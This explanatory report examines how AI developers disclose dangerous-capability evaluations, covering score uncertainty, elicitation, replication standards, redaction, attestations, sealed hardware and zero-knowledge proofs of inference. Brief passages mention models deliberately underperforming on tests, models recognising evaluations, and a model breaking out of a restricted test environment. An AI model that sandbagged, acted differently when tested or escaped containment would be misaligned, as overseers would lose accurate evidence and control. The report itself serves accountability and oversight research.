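Three further requirements concern the decision. The company must predict how much the model could improve with better prompts and tools over the next three to six months, and also over the next 12 to 24 months if anyone will be able to download it. It must report how long its staff had to consider the results before release, because a team with only a few hours could easily miss something. It must also mention any notable disagreement, because readers should trust a five-to-three decision differently from a unanimous one.

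### Does 62 out of 100 rule out the danger?

Suppose a company gives a model 100 questions about laboratory work, and the model answers 62 correctly. The company states in its report that a score below 70% rules out a dangerous level of skill, and concludes that the model has not reached that level.

The 100 questions are a sample of all the questions that the testers could have asked, so luck affects the score. The standard error measures by how much:

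√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9.5 points, on each side of the score, from 52.5% to 71.5%. If testers drew many fresh sets of 100 questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

This interval includes 70%, so the result doesn't rule out the danger even under the company's own rule. Even if only the upper end matters, since nobody worries that the model is worse than it looks, a model with a true success rate of exactly 70% would still score 62 or lower about one time in 20. That is a substantial risk of error when the subject is biological weapons. The whole interval would have fallen below 70% if the model had got no more than 60 questions right. On a longer test of 150 questions, a score of 62% would have been just low enough.

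Repeating the same 100 questions reduces only part of the uncertainty in a score. Suppose the model always gets 50 of them right, always gets 26 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 24. Its score will average 62. After running the test ten times, the company could publish "62%, plus or minus 1.5" and appear to be far below the limit. But this margin covers only the random variation in the model's answers to these particular questions. If it also covered the variation from the choice of questions, the interval after ten runs would be about 54 to 70, with its upper end slightly above the limit. Readers therefore need to know what a margin of error covers as well as its size.

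None of these intervals accounts for weak elicitation. The table uses invented figures to show how three changes to the test might affect the score. A determined user could try all three changes.

| How the company runs the test | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, simple prompt, refusals counted as wrong | 62 | 52–72 |
| A stronger prompt | 68 | 59–77 |
| Five attempts per question, any right answer counts | 73 | 64–82 |
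| Refusal training removed | 71 | 62–80 |

The stronger prompt tells the model to check each step before answering, and this corrects six of its mistakes.

With five attempts, the model gets at least one right answer on almost all of the 24 questions where it has an even chance of being right on each attempt, because the probability of five failures in a row is only one in 32. This raises its score by about 11 points. The extra attempts help only users who can recognise the right answer, perhaps by trying each suggestion in a laboratory. If the company counted a question as correct only when at least three of the five answers were right, the average score would stay at 62.

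In the last row, the company marked 38 questions as wrong, including 12 that the model refused to answer. A version without refusal training answered nine of those 12 correctly. Refusals made an even larger difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on OpenAI's test of practical know-how.

A reader can't add these gains together, because a better prompt and extra attempts may fix some of the same mistakes. But any one of the gains could undermine the company's conclusion. If the report contained only the score and the 70% limit, nobody outside the company could tell which of the four rows the score came from.

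### What a rerun needs

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists four reasons for publishing details of a test, including to let other evaluators replicate the test or its methods where feasible. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can earn full marks under STREAM without making replication possible, because the model, the tools or the questions may be private. STREAM often accepts a description or a sample of material that other evaluators would need in full to rerun the test.

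| Material | What STREAM requires for full marks | What a rerun needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The number of questions and one example, which may have parts blacked out | Every question, with any pictures or files |
| Prompts | How the testers designed them, with examples if possible | The exact text, including standing instructions and sample answers |
| Tool setup | A detailed description, or the name of a public framework | The code and software versions, and a copy of the computer environment |
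| Settings | Limits on time and length, and sampling settings | The same |
| Grader | A description or sample of the grading instructions; for an AI grader, its name, any changes to it and an example prompt | The full answer key and instructions, and the exact version of any AI grader |
| Model identifier | Which versions the company tested, and how they compare with the released one | A dated identifier for a version that outsiders can still use, with the same safeguards |
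| Full logs | Nothing | Every prompt, answer, tool call and grade |

Small differences in test software can have large effects on scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta. Testers reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for it on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The scores differed because the testers used different testing programs. An outsider who tried to repeat the higher score with the other program would have been about 15 points short, and might have suspected the first testers of cheating.

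A name such as "GPT-6.2 Astra" is not enough to identify a model, as the two variants in SecureBio's test of DNA orders showed. The company that supplies a model, or the software that runs it, can also affect its answers.

People who never rerun a test can still use its complete logs to grade the answers again, look for questions the model misunderstood, and check whether refusals lowered the score. Outsiders with the transcripts of OpenAI's protein test could have found the revealing label. Logs also remain useful after a company has retired the model and nobody can run the test again.

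Anyone who reruns a test can use the logs to compare the two runs question by question. Matching totals can be misleading. In the example above, two runs that both scored 62 would typically disagree on about 12 questions by chance. If they disagreed on 40, something about the setup had probably changed.

Public records of AI tests usually lack even basic settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined 50,461 results from AI tests of all kinds, including many unrelated to safety. For most tests, they looked only for the maximum answer length and the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. For agent tasks, they also looked for the testing software and the test's plan and limits. At least one of the required items was missing from 96.5% of the results.

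In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model on the same test. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Some settings may be missing only because nobody copied them into the database. However, the list of basic settings was very short. It left out, for example, the hardware and the random seed, a number that lets software repeat the same random choices.

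### Audit Cards and Transparency Reports

Two other proposals cover matters that STREAM treats lightly. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on the circumstances of a test. It recommends that evaluators justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. An audit card would also record who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

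Staufer and colleagues refer readers to other guidance for the details of the test itself, so an audit card alone would not be enough to rerun it. The card would help someone understand why a rerun gave a different result. For example, the first team might have had a month and a version without safeguards, while the second had a week with the public product. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

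An audit card should also include contact details, a way to submit corrections, and the conditions under which the results expire, such as substantial further training of the model. Five of the 20 reports gave the public a way to send feedback or corrections. None stated when its results would expire, though someone reading a report months later needs to know whether it still applies.

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes much broader reports, modelled on those in which social media companies regularly disclose government requests and the posts they remove. The reports would cover 100 indicators, including how the company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. Tests are only one part of the proposal, but it is more useful than STREAM for rerunning a test because it includes the specific prompts and code.

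Bommasani and colleagues illustrate why a report must state how a model was prompted with Google's comparison of its Gemini model with GPT-4 on MMLU. Google had prompted Gemini to reason step by step, while GPT-4's score came from a simpler method with five sample questions. Part of the difference between these seemingly comparable scores might have come from the prompting.

They also want someone other than the company to decide what goes into the report. Social media companies chose what to report themselves, and could concentrate on whatever made them look good. If an AI company won't disclose an item, it should keep the heading and, where possible, explain why the item is missing. Readers can then see the gap and ask about it.

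Someone writing a report could sensibly use STREAM as the outline, add prompts and code as Bommasani and colleagues suggest, and include a page on the evaluators based on Audit Cards. The people who ran the test already have most of this information, and collecting it as they work would be much easier than reconstructing it just before a release.

### Where to publish

A report should have a permanent address that is easy to find. Bommasani and colleagues recommend publishing the report on the developer's website and wherever people can get the model. Meta's Llama 2, for instance, was available through GitHub, Microsoft Azure and Hugging Face, and many users would never have visited Meta's site. Governments could also collect the reports in one database, as the EU does with transparency reports from large online platforms.

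The report's web address should stay the same when the report changes, and old versions should remain available. OpenAI's change log for its GPT-6 Astra card shows how soon corrections can be necessary. A useful change log entry gives the date, the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change. Without that record, someone who quoted the old figure accurately may appear to have made it up.

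Batzner and colleagues apply a strict version of this rule in Every Eval Ever, a public database of test results. Nobody can alter a record once the database has accepted it, so anyone who finds an error has to add an explicit correction or retraction. If two testers get different scores for the same model, the database keeps both, along with the details that might explain the difference.

Results should also be published in a format that software can read, because comparing hundreds of results from PDF tables by hand is slow and can introduce copying errors. Every Eval Ever uses JSON, a common text format in which every value has a label. Each record covers who ran the test, which model they used and how they got access to it, the settings, and what the score means. Readers need that explanation because 0.31 could be a good score on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but a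 poor one on a programming test. Unknown settings are marked as missing instead of being filled in with the usual values.

A separate, optional file can hold the prompts, answers and grades for each question, so a company could publish the summary record for a biology test and keep the questions private. The format also requires little extra work, because Batzner and colleagues provide programs that automatically convert results from three popular testing tools.

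The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the database, also encourages developers to post their results on Hugging Face, where the scores appear on the model's page with a link to the full record. Developers who find a wrong or missing number for their model can report it in the project's public discussions.

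## Withholding details while keeping a claim checkable

Anyone who reruns a test needs every question, prompt and log. A company has good reasons to withhold some of these, but none that justify hiding everything about the test. Some details would help an attacker, and others are trade secrets or would weaken the company's security. Test questions also lose their value once models train on them.

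### How far each reason reaches

In biology, the strongest reason for secrecy is that published details could help an attacker. This reason applies to the names of pathogens, the laboratory steps in a model's answers, and any jailbreak that still works. McCaslin and colleagues also worry about "attention hazards", where a harmless-looking fact points attackers toward a promising idea. But an attacker gains nothing from knowing that a test had 322 questions, that the model refused 7% of them, or that experts averaged 22%.

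Companies can often describe a serious safety failure without helping anyone exploit it. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The filters did not run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026, after it had ended, when the dates and the number of chats were of no use to an attacker.

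Test questions need protection for a different reason. AI companies train models on huge amounts of text, and if that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model can answer 62% of the questions on a 100-question test without having seen them. If it has memorised the answers to 20 leaked questions, it will get those 20 right and about 62% of the other 80. Its total will be roughly 70, about eight points higher than it would have scored without the leak.

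A leaked test of behaviour can make a model look better than it is. A model that has read a test for deception, for example, may pass it and still deceive people elsewhere. Leaking a test for dangerous abilities leads to a safer mistake, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

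The Next Web notes that the August report covers evaluations that had leaked into training data. Companies can also inflate a score without a leak. McCaslin and colleagues cite research on general ability tests in which companies tried several variants of a model and ended up fitting the model to particular benchmarks.

The risk of leaks justifies hiding a test's questions and answers only while the test is in use, and it does not justify hiding how the company graded the answers or counted refusals. Once a company retires a test, as OpenAI did with its DNA design test, it can publish the questions unless they are hazardous.

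Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding details, because most of a test report contains none. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what the provider of a closed model would want to hide, including the model's weights (the billions of numbers it learned in training), the number and size of its layers, its hidden instructions and its hidden reasoning. A reader can judge most tests without any of these. Elicitation is the hard case, because a prompt or training method that gets the best results from a model in a virology test may also be worth money in a commercial product.

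If a company publishes weaknesses in how it guards its weights or monitors its staff and models, thieves could exploit them, and future AI models might learn about them from training data. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, describes how Anthropic withheld weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This is a sensible precaution, but readers lose the evidence they most need to judge whether the monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, so someone outside the company should see that evidence.

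### Notices, delays, samples and attestations

The easiest remedy is a redaction notice, but it leaves readers most dependent on the company's word. A good notice describes what the company removed, how much, and why. It also states whether any conclusion depends on the missing material, so readers know which conclusions to treat with caution. A notice might say, "We removed two paragraphs about a purification step because they could help an attacker. Our conclusion that the model is below the threshold depends partly on them."

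Companies do not always give this much information. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. A reader could learn little from that entry except that something was missing.

Anthropic has since changed the redaction rules in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The August report's account of changes to the policy includes a section on the scope and transparency of redactions. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the updated policy requires Anthropic to disclose redactions and lets it split the review of unredacted text among several reviewers.

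Anthropic's stated grounds for redacting text from its risk reports have become slightly broader. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) removed text that would "directly increase risks related to misuse", or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. In its April 2026 risk report on the Mythos Preview model, it dropped the word "directly" and added "proprietary" information to the second ground.

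Anthropic itself weighs the public benefit against its commercial interest, so readers need someone else to check that judgment. For the pilot report, it showed all the redacted text to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. In August it also published a review by its own model, Claude, of the risk assessment. The Next Web reports that Claude criticised the redactions, which included one entire incident. Claude is hardly an independent reviewer, since Anthropic trained it, but outsiders can at least use its criticism to press the company to disclose more.

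METR's reviews have more informative notices. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but that it redacted nothing and they made only minor changes after its feedback. (Anthropic did redact material from a later METR assessment, in November.) For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers used five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February report. They tried to mark every conclusion that relied on nonpublic evidence, so readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust.

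A company can also publish the withheld material after a delay. Readers have to trust the company at first, but they can check its claims later, and a company that expects to be checked has a reason to be careful. Delay suits weaknesses that the company will soon fix and test questions that it will soon retire. It also suits many trade secrets, because leading models now have successors within months. It does not suit instructions for making a pathogen, which will be as dangerous in ten years as they are today. The original report should name the release date, or the event that will trigger release, because otherwise the company could postpone publication indefinitely.

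A company can publish a sample of its test questions and leave the rest with a neutral party, such as a university or a testing institute. The neutral party should choose the sample at random, because a company choosing its own could easily avoid every faulty question. If 20 of a test's 200 questions are faulty, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 89% of the time. Readers could judge the sampled questions themselves, but they would have to trust the neutral party to choose fairly and guard the rest.

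The neutral party could also run the test on each new model. But testing a model through a company's ordinary service means sending the questions to the company's computers, where the company could record them. Readers would again have to trust a promise not to train on them.

Some material is too dangerous to publish even as a sample. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company give these details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety or security institute, and print the third party's statement in its report. They identify the STREAM criteria where such hazards are most likely, but a company may also use a third-party statement for other criteria if it reasonably believes that publishing the details would be against the public interest.

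In an attestation, the institute might confirm only that it received the missing pages, or that the public summary describes them accurately, or that they support the company's conclusion. For the pilot report, Anthropic instead asked METR whether the company had been right to redact the text. A reviewer could answer yes and still think the company's conclusion was wrong. The attestation should therefore name the material the institute saw, the question it answered, and anything it requested but did not receive.

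Anthropic's policy allows splitting the review, so a biologist could read only the biology passages and a security expert only the security passages. Fewer people would then know all the secrets, but neither reviewer could check the whole of an argument that depends on both subjects. For example, a company might argue that a model with dangerous biological knowledge is safe because thieves can't steal it.

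An attestation is also less useful if the company can veto it. Readers would then see only the statements the company was willing to publish, and could not tell whether a missing statement meant that no one had checked the claim or that a reviewer had objected to it.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the test in advance

A company can show, without publishing a test, that it did not change the test after seeing the results. It needs a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to work out a file from its hash, or to make a second file with the same hash.

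The company puts the whole plan into one file, with the questions, answer key, prompts, number of attempts, treatment of refusals, and the score it would consider dangerous. It adds a long random number so that nobody can work out the contents by checking guesses against the file's fingerprint. It then publishes the fingerprint in a public log that it cannot edit, runs the test and reports the score. Later it gives the file to an auditor or publishes it. Anyone with the file can recompute the fingerprint and check whether it matches the published one.

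With a small change, this method also works for samples. The company makes a separate fingerprint for each question, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until one is left. It publishes only that one. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree, and Song uses it for the much larger record of a model's calculations. For a test of 200 questions, the company can prove that a question was in the original set by revealing the question, its random number and at most eight other fingerprints. A neutral party could pick 20 questions at random after the test, and the company could not replace the ones with bad results.

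A fingerprint shows only that the plan existed by a certain date. The company might already have run the test in private and known the score would be reassuring. It might also publish fingerprints of ten different plans and later reveal only the one that went well. A numbered public list of all its plans would expose the second trick, because readers could ask about the other nine.

The company can prevent both the first trick and training on leaked questions by publishing a fingerprint of the model's weights before a neutral party writes the questions. The model cannot have trained on questions that did not exist yet. This works only if someone confirms that the model being tested matches the fingerprint, without the company handing over the weights.

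### Running the test in sealed hardware

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, which Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". Even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read its memory or interfere with its work. Schnabl and colleagues designed a way to use one for AI tests when the company will not share its model and the auditor will not share the questions. It has five steps:

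1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The sealed environment starts up from published software and creates a fresh encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the software and the key.
3. The company and the auditor check the signature. The company then encrypts its model, the auditor encrypts the test, and both send their files to the sealed environment, which alone can decrypt them.
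4. The environment takes fingerprints of the model and the test, runs the test, and releases a single overall result.
5. The hardware signs a record linking the fingerprints to the result, and the record goes into a public log.

The company could later serve the model to customers from another sealed environment, which would stop if the model's fingerprint did not match the one in the log and would sign each answer. This would prevent the company from testing one version and selling another, even by accident.

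Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and ran three sets of 500 prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with eight billion weights. The sealed model produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without the seal and $0.12 on the graphics chip. Sealing roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest of the 48-fold difference came from running without a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with a sealed mode could bring the overhead down to about five times.

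They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the graphics chip. In a test for dangerous abilities, a drop of that size could put the compressed model below a threshold that the full model would cross. The hardware can sign a record of which full model the compressed one came from, but that record does not show that the two are equally capable.

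This method requires trust in whoever makes the hardware, in this case Amazon. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of sealed environment. An auditor could repeat the test on hardware from several makers, so that faking a result would require compromising all of them. But the company's model and the auditor's questions would then be on more systems, and breaking into one would be enough to leak them. Song adds that the method works only on chips with the feature, which rules out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

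The secrecy can also hide flaws in the test. OpenAI found the revealing label in its protein test by reading the transcripts, but Schnabl and colleagues' system releases only a total score, so nobody could find a flaw like that from the signed record. An auditor could write the test program to release more, but every released transcript would reveal a test question.

### Proving what a model wrote

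A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. A company can use one to prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. For a language model, the calculation turns a prompt into an answer, and the secret numbers are the weights.

The obstacle has been the time such proofs take. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) put them at thousands of times slower than running the model. In tests described in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system called zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters.

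Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider first publishes a commitment, which acts as a fingerprint of the model's weights, and then answers requests as usual. Afterwards, a separate program takes a batch of requests and produces a proof for each one that the committed model generated the answer. The customer or an auditor can check the proof on an ordinary processor without learning anything about the weights.

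Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only about 17 billion of those parameters for each token. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that FlashProve's work grows with the number of parameters used per token, rather than the total. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests.

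One Nvidia H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Proving takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

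That is impractical for every customer request but feasible for some safety tests. Suppose a company wanted to prove all the answers in a 322-question test, the length of SecureBio's virology test, and each question-and-answer pair was 1,024 tokens long. One chip could produce the proofs in about 50 minutes. They would take up 6 GB, and an auditor could check them in an hour and a half.

The limit of 1,024 tokens per request is a more serious problem. Current models often write much more than that while reasoning about one hard question. An agent task, such as GPT-6 Astra's 29-hour attack on a web browser, far exceeds the limit.

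*Sable* (2026) describes another new system and compares proving times per parameter per token. The times below are in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). They come from different hardware, so only large differences are meaningful.

| System | Model | Proving time per parameter and token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (17 billion in use) | 0.56, counting only parameters in use | Yes |
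| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.48–0.75 | No |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that saves time by proving less. The provider commits to a record of all the model's intermediate calculations, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for Llama 2 7B, and then reveals only some of them for checking. This is much faster than zkLLM, but the guarantee no longer rests on cryptography alone, because it also depends on an assumption about how much internal calculations differ between models.

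Song, an independent researcher, objects that FlashProve proves the wrong calculation. Language models normally run on rounded decimal numbers, but FlashProve substitutes a version that uses whole numbers. The two versions can give different answers, especially over long texts or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. When they differ, an honest provider could not prove the answer it gave. The model proven in a safety test may therefore behave slightly differently from the one customers use.

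Song's own system works with the model as it normally runs and checks a random sample of the calculations. Under its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the words, on every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit on such cheating from 50% to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song has produced full proofs only for models much smaller than Maverick.

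FlashProve could contain mistakes. Its developers proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They also wrote two checkers, a slow reference version in Lean and a fast one for daily use, which agreed on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

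The simplest application, proving which version of a model is running, may be the most useful for outside testers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research workshop, describes this as feasible with current methods. An auditor could then tell whether a company had changed the model since the test. SecureBio faced this problem with its two variants of GPT-6.2 Astra. Any retraining would have changed the weights, and therefore the fingerprint.

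### A correct proof of a bad test

Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose model scored 62 out of 100, used all of these methods. It publishes a fingerprint of its plan, runs the test in sealed hardware and proves that its model wrote every answer. All the checks succeed, which confirms that the company followed its plan. But the plan was a poor way to find out whether the model is dangerous, because it didn't include removing the refusal training, which would have raised the score above the company's limit of 70%.

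A proof also cannot fix a test that measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI feared its DNA design test might. And a proof of one run does not show how many other runs a company left out.

A proof about a model's weights also doesn't cover safeguards such as filters, which are often separate programs. Song excludes filters from the first version of FlashProve-Next, though a provider could make a separate commitment for each one. Without those commitments, a company could prove that it was serving the tested model while its filters were off, as Anthropic's were for those 133 million chats.

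The hardest case is a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, a behavior studied in research that Schnabl and colleagues cite. A zero-knowledge proof would establish beyond reasonable doubt that such a model gave the wrong answers, but a reader could easily mistake this for proof that the model was unable to answer correctly.

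## How much companies publish by choice

Few AI companies publish the prompts and code that an outsider would need to rerun their risk tests, let alone a cryptographic proof of the results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 companies and found that only IBM did. Almost no laws then required companies to publish such tests, so the index mostly measures voluntary disclosure.

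### The Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large model that can do many tasks and that other companies can build products on. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and several other universities have used an index to score the companies that make these models on how much they disclose. The index has 100 indicators, each a question with a written standard for a satisfactory answer, and a company gets a point for each one it meets. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles misuse.

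The researchers asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled the reports themselves from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people then scored all 13 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

An answer can fail for being too vague. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, for example, the scorers objected that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had not distinguished between web pages it collected itself and existing datasets.

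Each company could respond to its first scores by correcting them or disclosing more. These responses raised the average score by almost ten points, so a company's score depends partly on how much work its staff put into the index.

The average score on the index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Most of the fall in 2025 came from changes to the index rather than from companies becoming more secretive. IBM scored 95 that year, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

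Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. A company could once get a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, even in terms as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The list of companies changed too. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four newcomers scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of six points, compared with 17 for the full list. Stricter indicators probably explain some of the six-point drop.

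But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published its computing, energy and carbon figures in 2024 and withheld them in 2025. Companies were also less willing to take part. In 2024, 74% of those invited agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. One company declined because it was too busy, and another because it did not consider itself an AI developer. Among the nine companies in both editions, Meta lost 29 points and the French company Mistral lost 37, while IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, gained.

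### Scores on tests and safeguards

A company's total score is a poor guide to its openness about safety tests, because only 14 of the 100 indicators concern tests of the model's abilities, its risks and the safeguards built into it. The table shows the points six of the companies earned on those 14, converted from the percentages Wan and colleagues published.

| Company and model | Abilities (of 4) | Risks (of 5) | Safeguards (of 5) | Total (of 14) |
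|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) met the indicator for risk testing, which requires companies to test for risks before release and publish the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because high scores on ability tests help sell a model, while a published risk could be used against the company in a lawsuit.

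Five companies named the outside organisations they hired to evaluate risks, and seven published the thresholds at which they would consider a risk too high. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, but none released enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not tell how much memorised answers had raised the scores.

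IBM's score shows that a company can publish risk tests in a form that others can repeat. But IBM had less to lose by publishing than a company competing to build the most capable model. IBM said one of its Granite 3 models cost about $10 million in total, and its customers are businesses, which may demand more documentation. Anthropic or OpenAI would reveal more information that rivals want, and would have to remove more hazardous material before publishing.

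All these scores are for models that were current in May 2025. They help show which kinds of information companies tend to withhold, but a company's newest card may not have the same gaps.

### Chinese companies

The largest count of published safety results concerns China. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures, which Reuters first reported:

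| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

That leaves 13 releases, which presumably had some safety information but no result that the researchers could match to a model.

The companies may have tested some of the 813 models without publishing the results. The 3.6% figure may also make current practice look worse than it is, because the count goes back to 2021, when publishing tests for dangerous abilities was not yet normal anywhere. The count also covers an average of 95 releases per company, many of them probably small models or minor variants that would not need their own report. Comparing these companies with American ones would require counting the American companies' releases in the same way.

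Companies published 22 of the 31 results only after launching the model. Several of these companies let anyone download their models' weights. They cannot recall copies that people have already made, so a worrying result published a month later would come too late to stop the release.

Disclosure in China may be improving. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, describes a recent disclosure by MiniMax, one of the nine companies. MiniMax said its new M4 model could find serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software and combine several flaws to break out of a restricted test environment. The model could also attack MiniMax's own systems, so the company strengthened its defences. MiniMax removed some abilities from the public version and is offering them only to a limited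 set of Chinese research institutions.

DeepSeek published a policy for managing systemic risks that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Readers can judge how DeepSeek applies the policy only if the company also publishes the tests behind its release decisions.

### The late and missing cards of 2025

Google, OpenAI and xAI signed voluntary safety commitments, including a promise of public transparency, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. In 2025 each company released a model without a system card, and each gave a different explanation.

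Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on March 25, 2025, and published nothing about its safety tests for three weeks. It told critics that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. The card appeared in mid-April, but it was six pages long and had little information on dangerous abilities. Google published a fuller version later that month. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had also checked the model.

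The word "experimental" described how finished Google thought the model was. It made little difference to the risk, since the public could already use the model. If the label were enough to justify postponing a model card, any company could delay publication indefinitely by keeping the label.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and said it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, said in May that the model was no more intelligent than o3, which had a system card, and introduced no new ways of interacting with a model. OpenAI also opened a web page with scores on routine safety tests, including GPT-4.1's.

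This is a better argument than Google's. If a stronger model is already safe enough to release, a weaker one from the same company is unlikely to give attackers new abilities. But a weaker model can still behave worse, for example by deceiving users more often or being easier to jailbreak, and readers need test results to know whether it does.

Anthropic made a similar argument in July 2026 but published a system card, so readers could check the comparison behind it. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the model is less capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). Anthropic also tested Opus 5 directly and reported no new worrying signs.

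xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, with no card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company in unusually harsh terms, one of them calling the release reckless. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI published the results on August 20, six weeks after the release. Until then, people outside the company had only Hendrycks's word that the tests existed and no information about what they had found.

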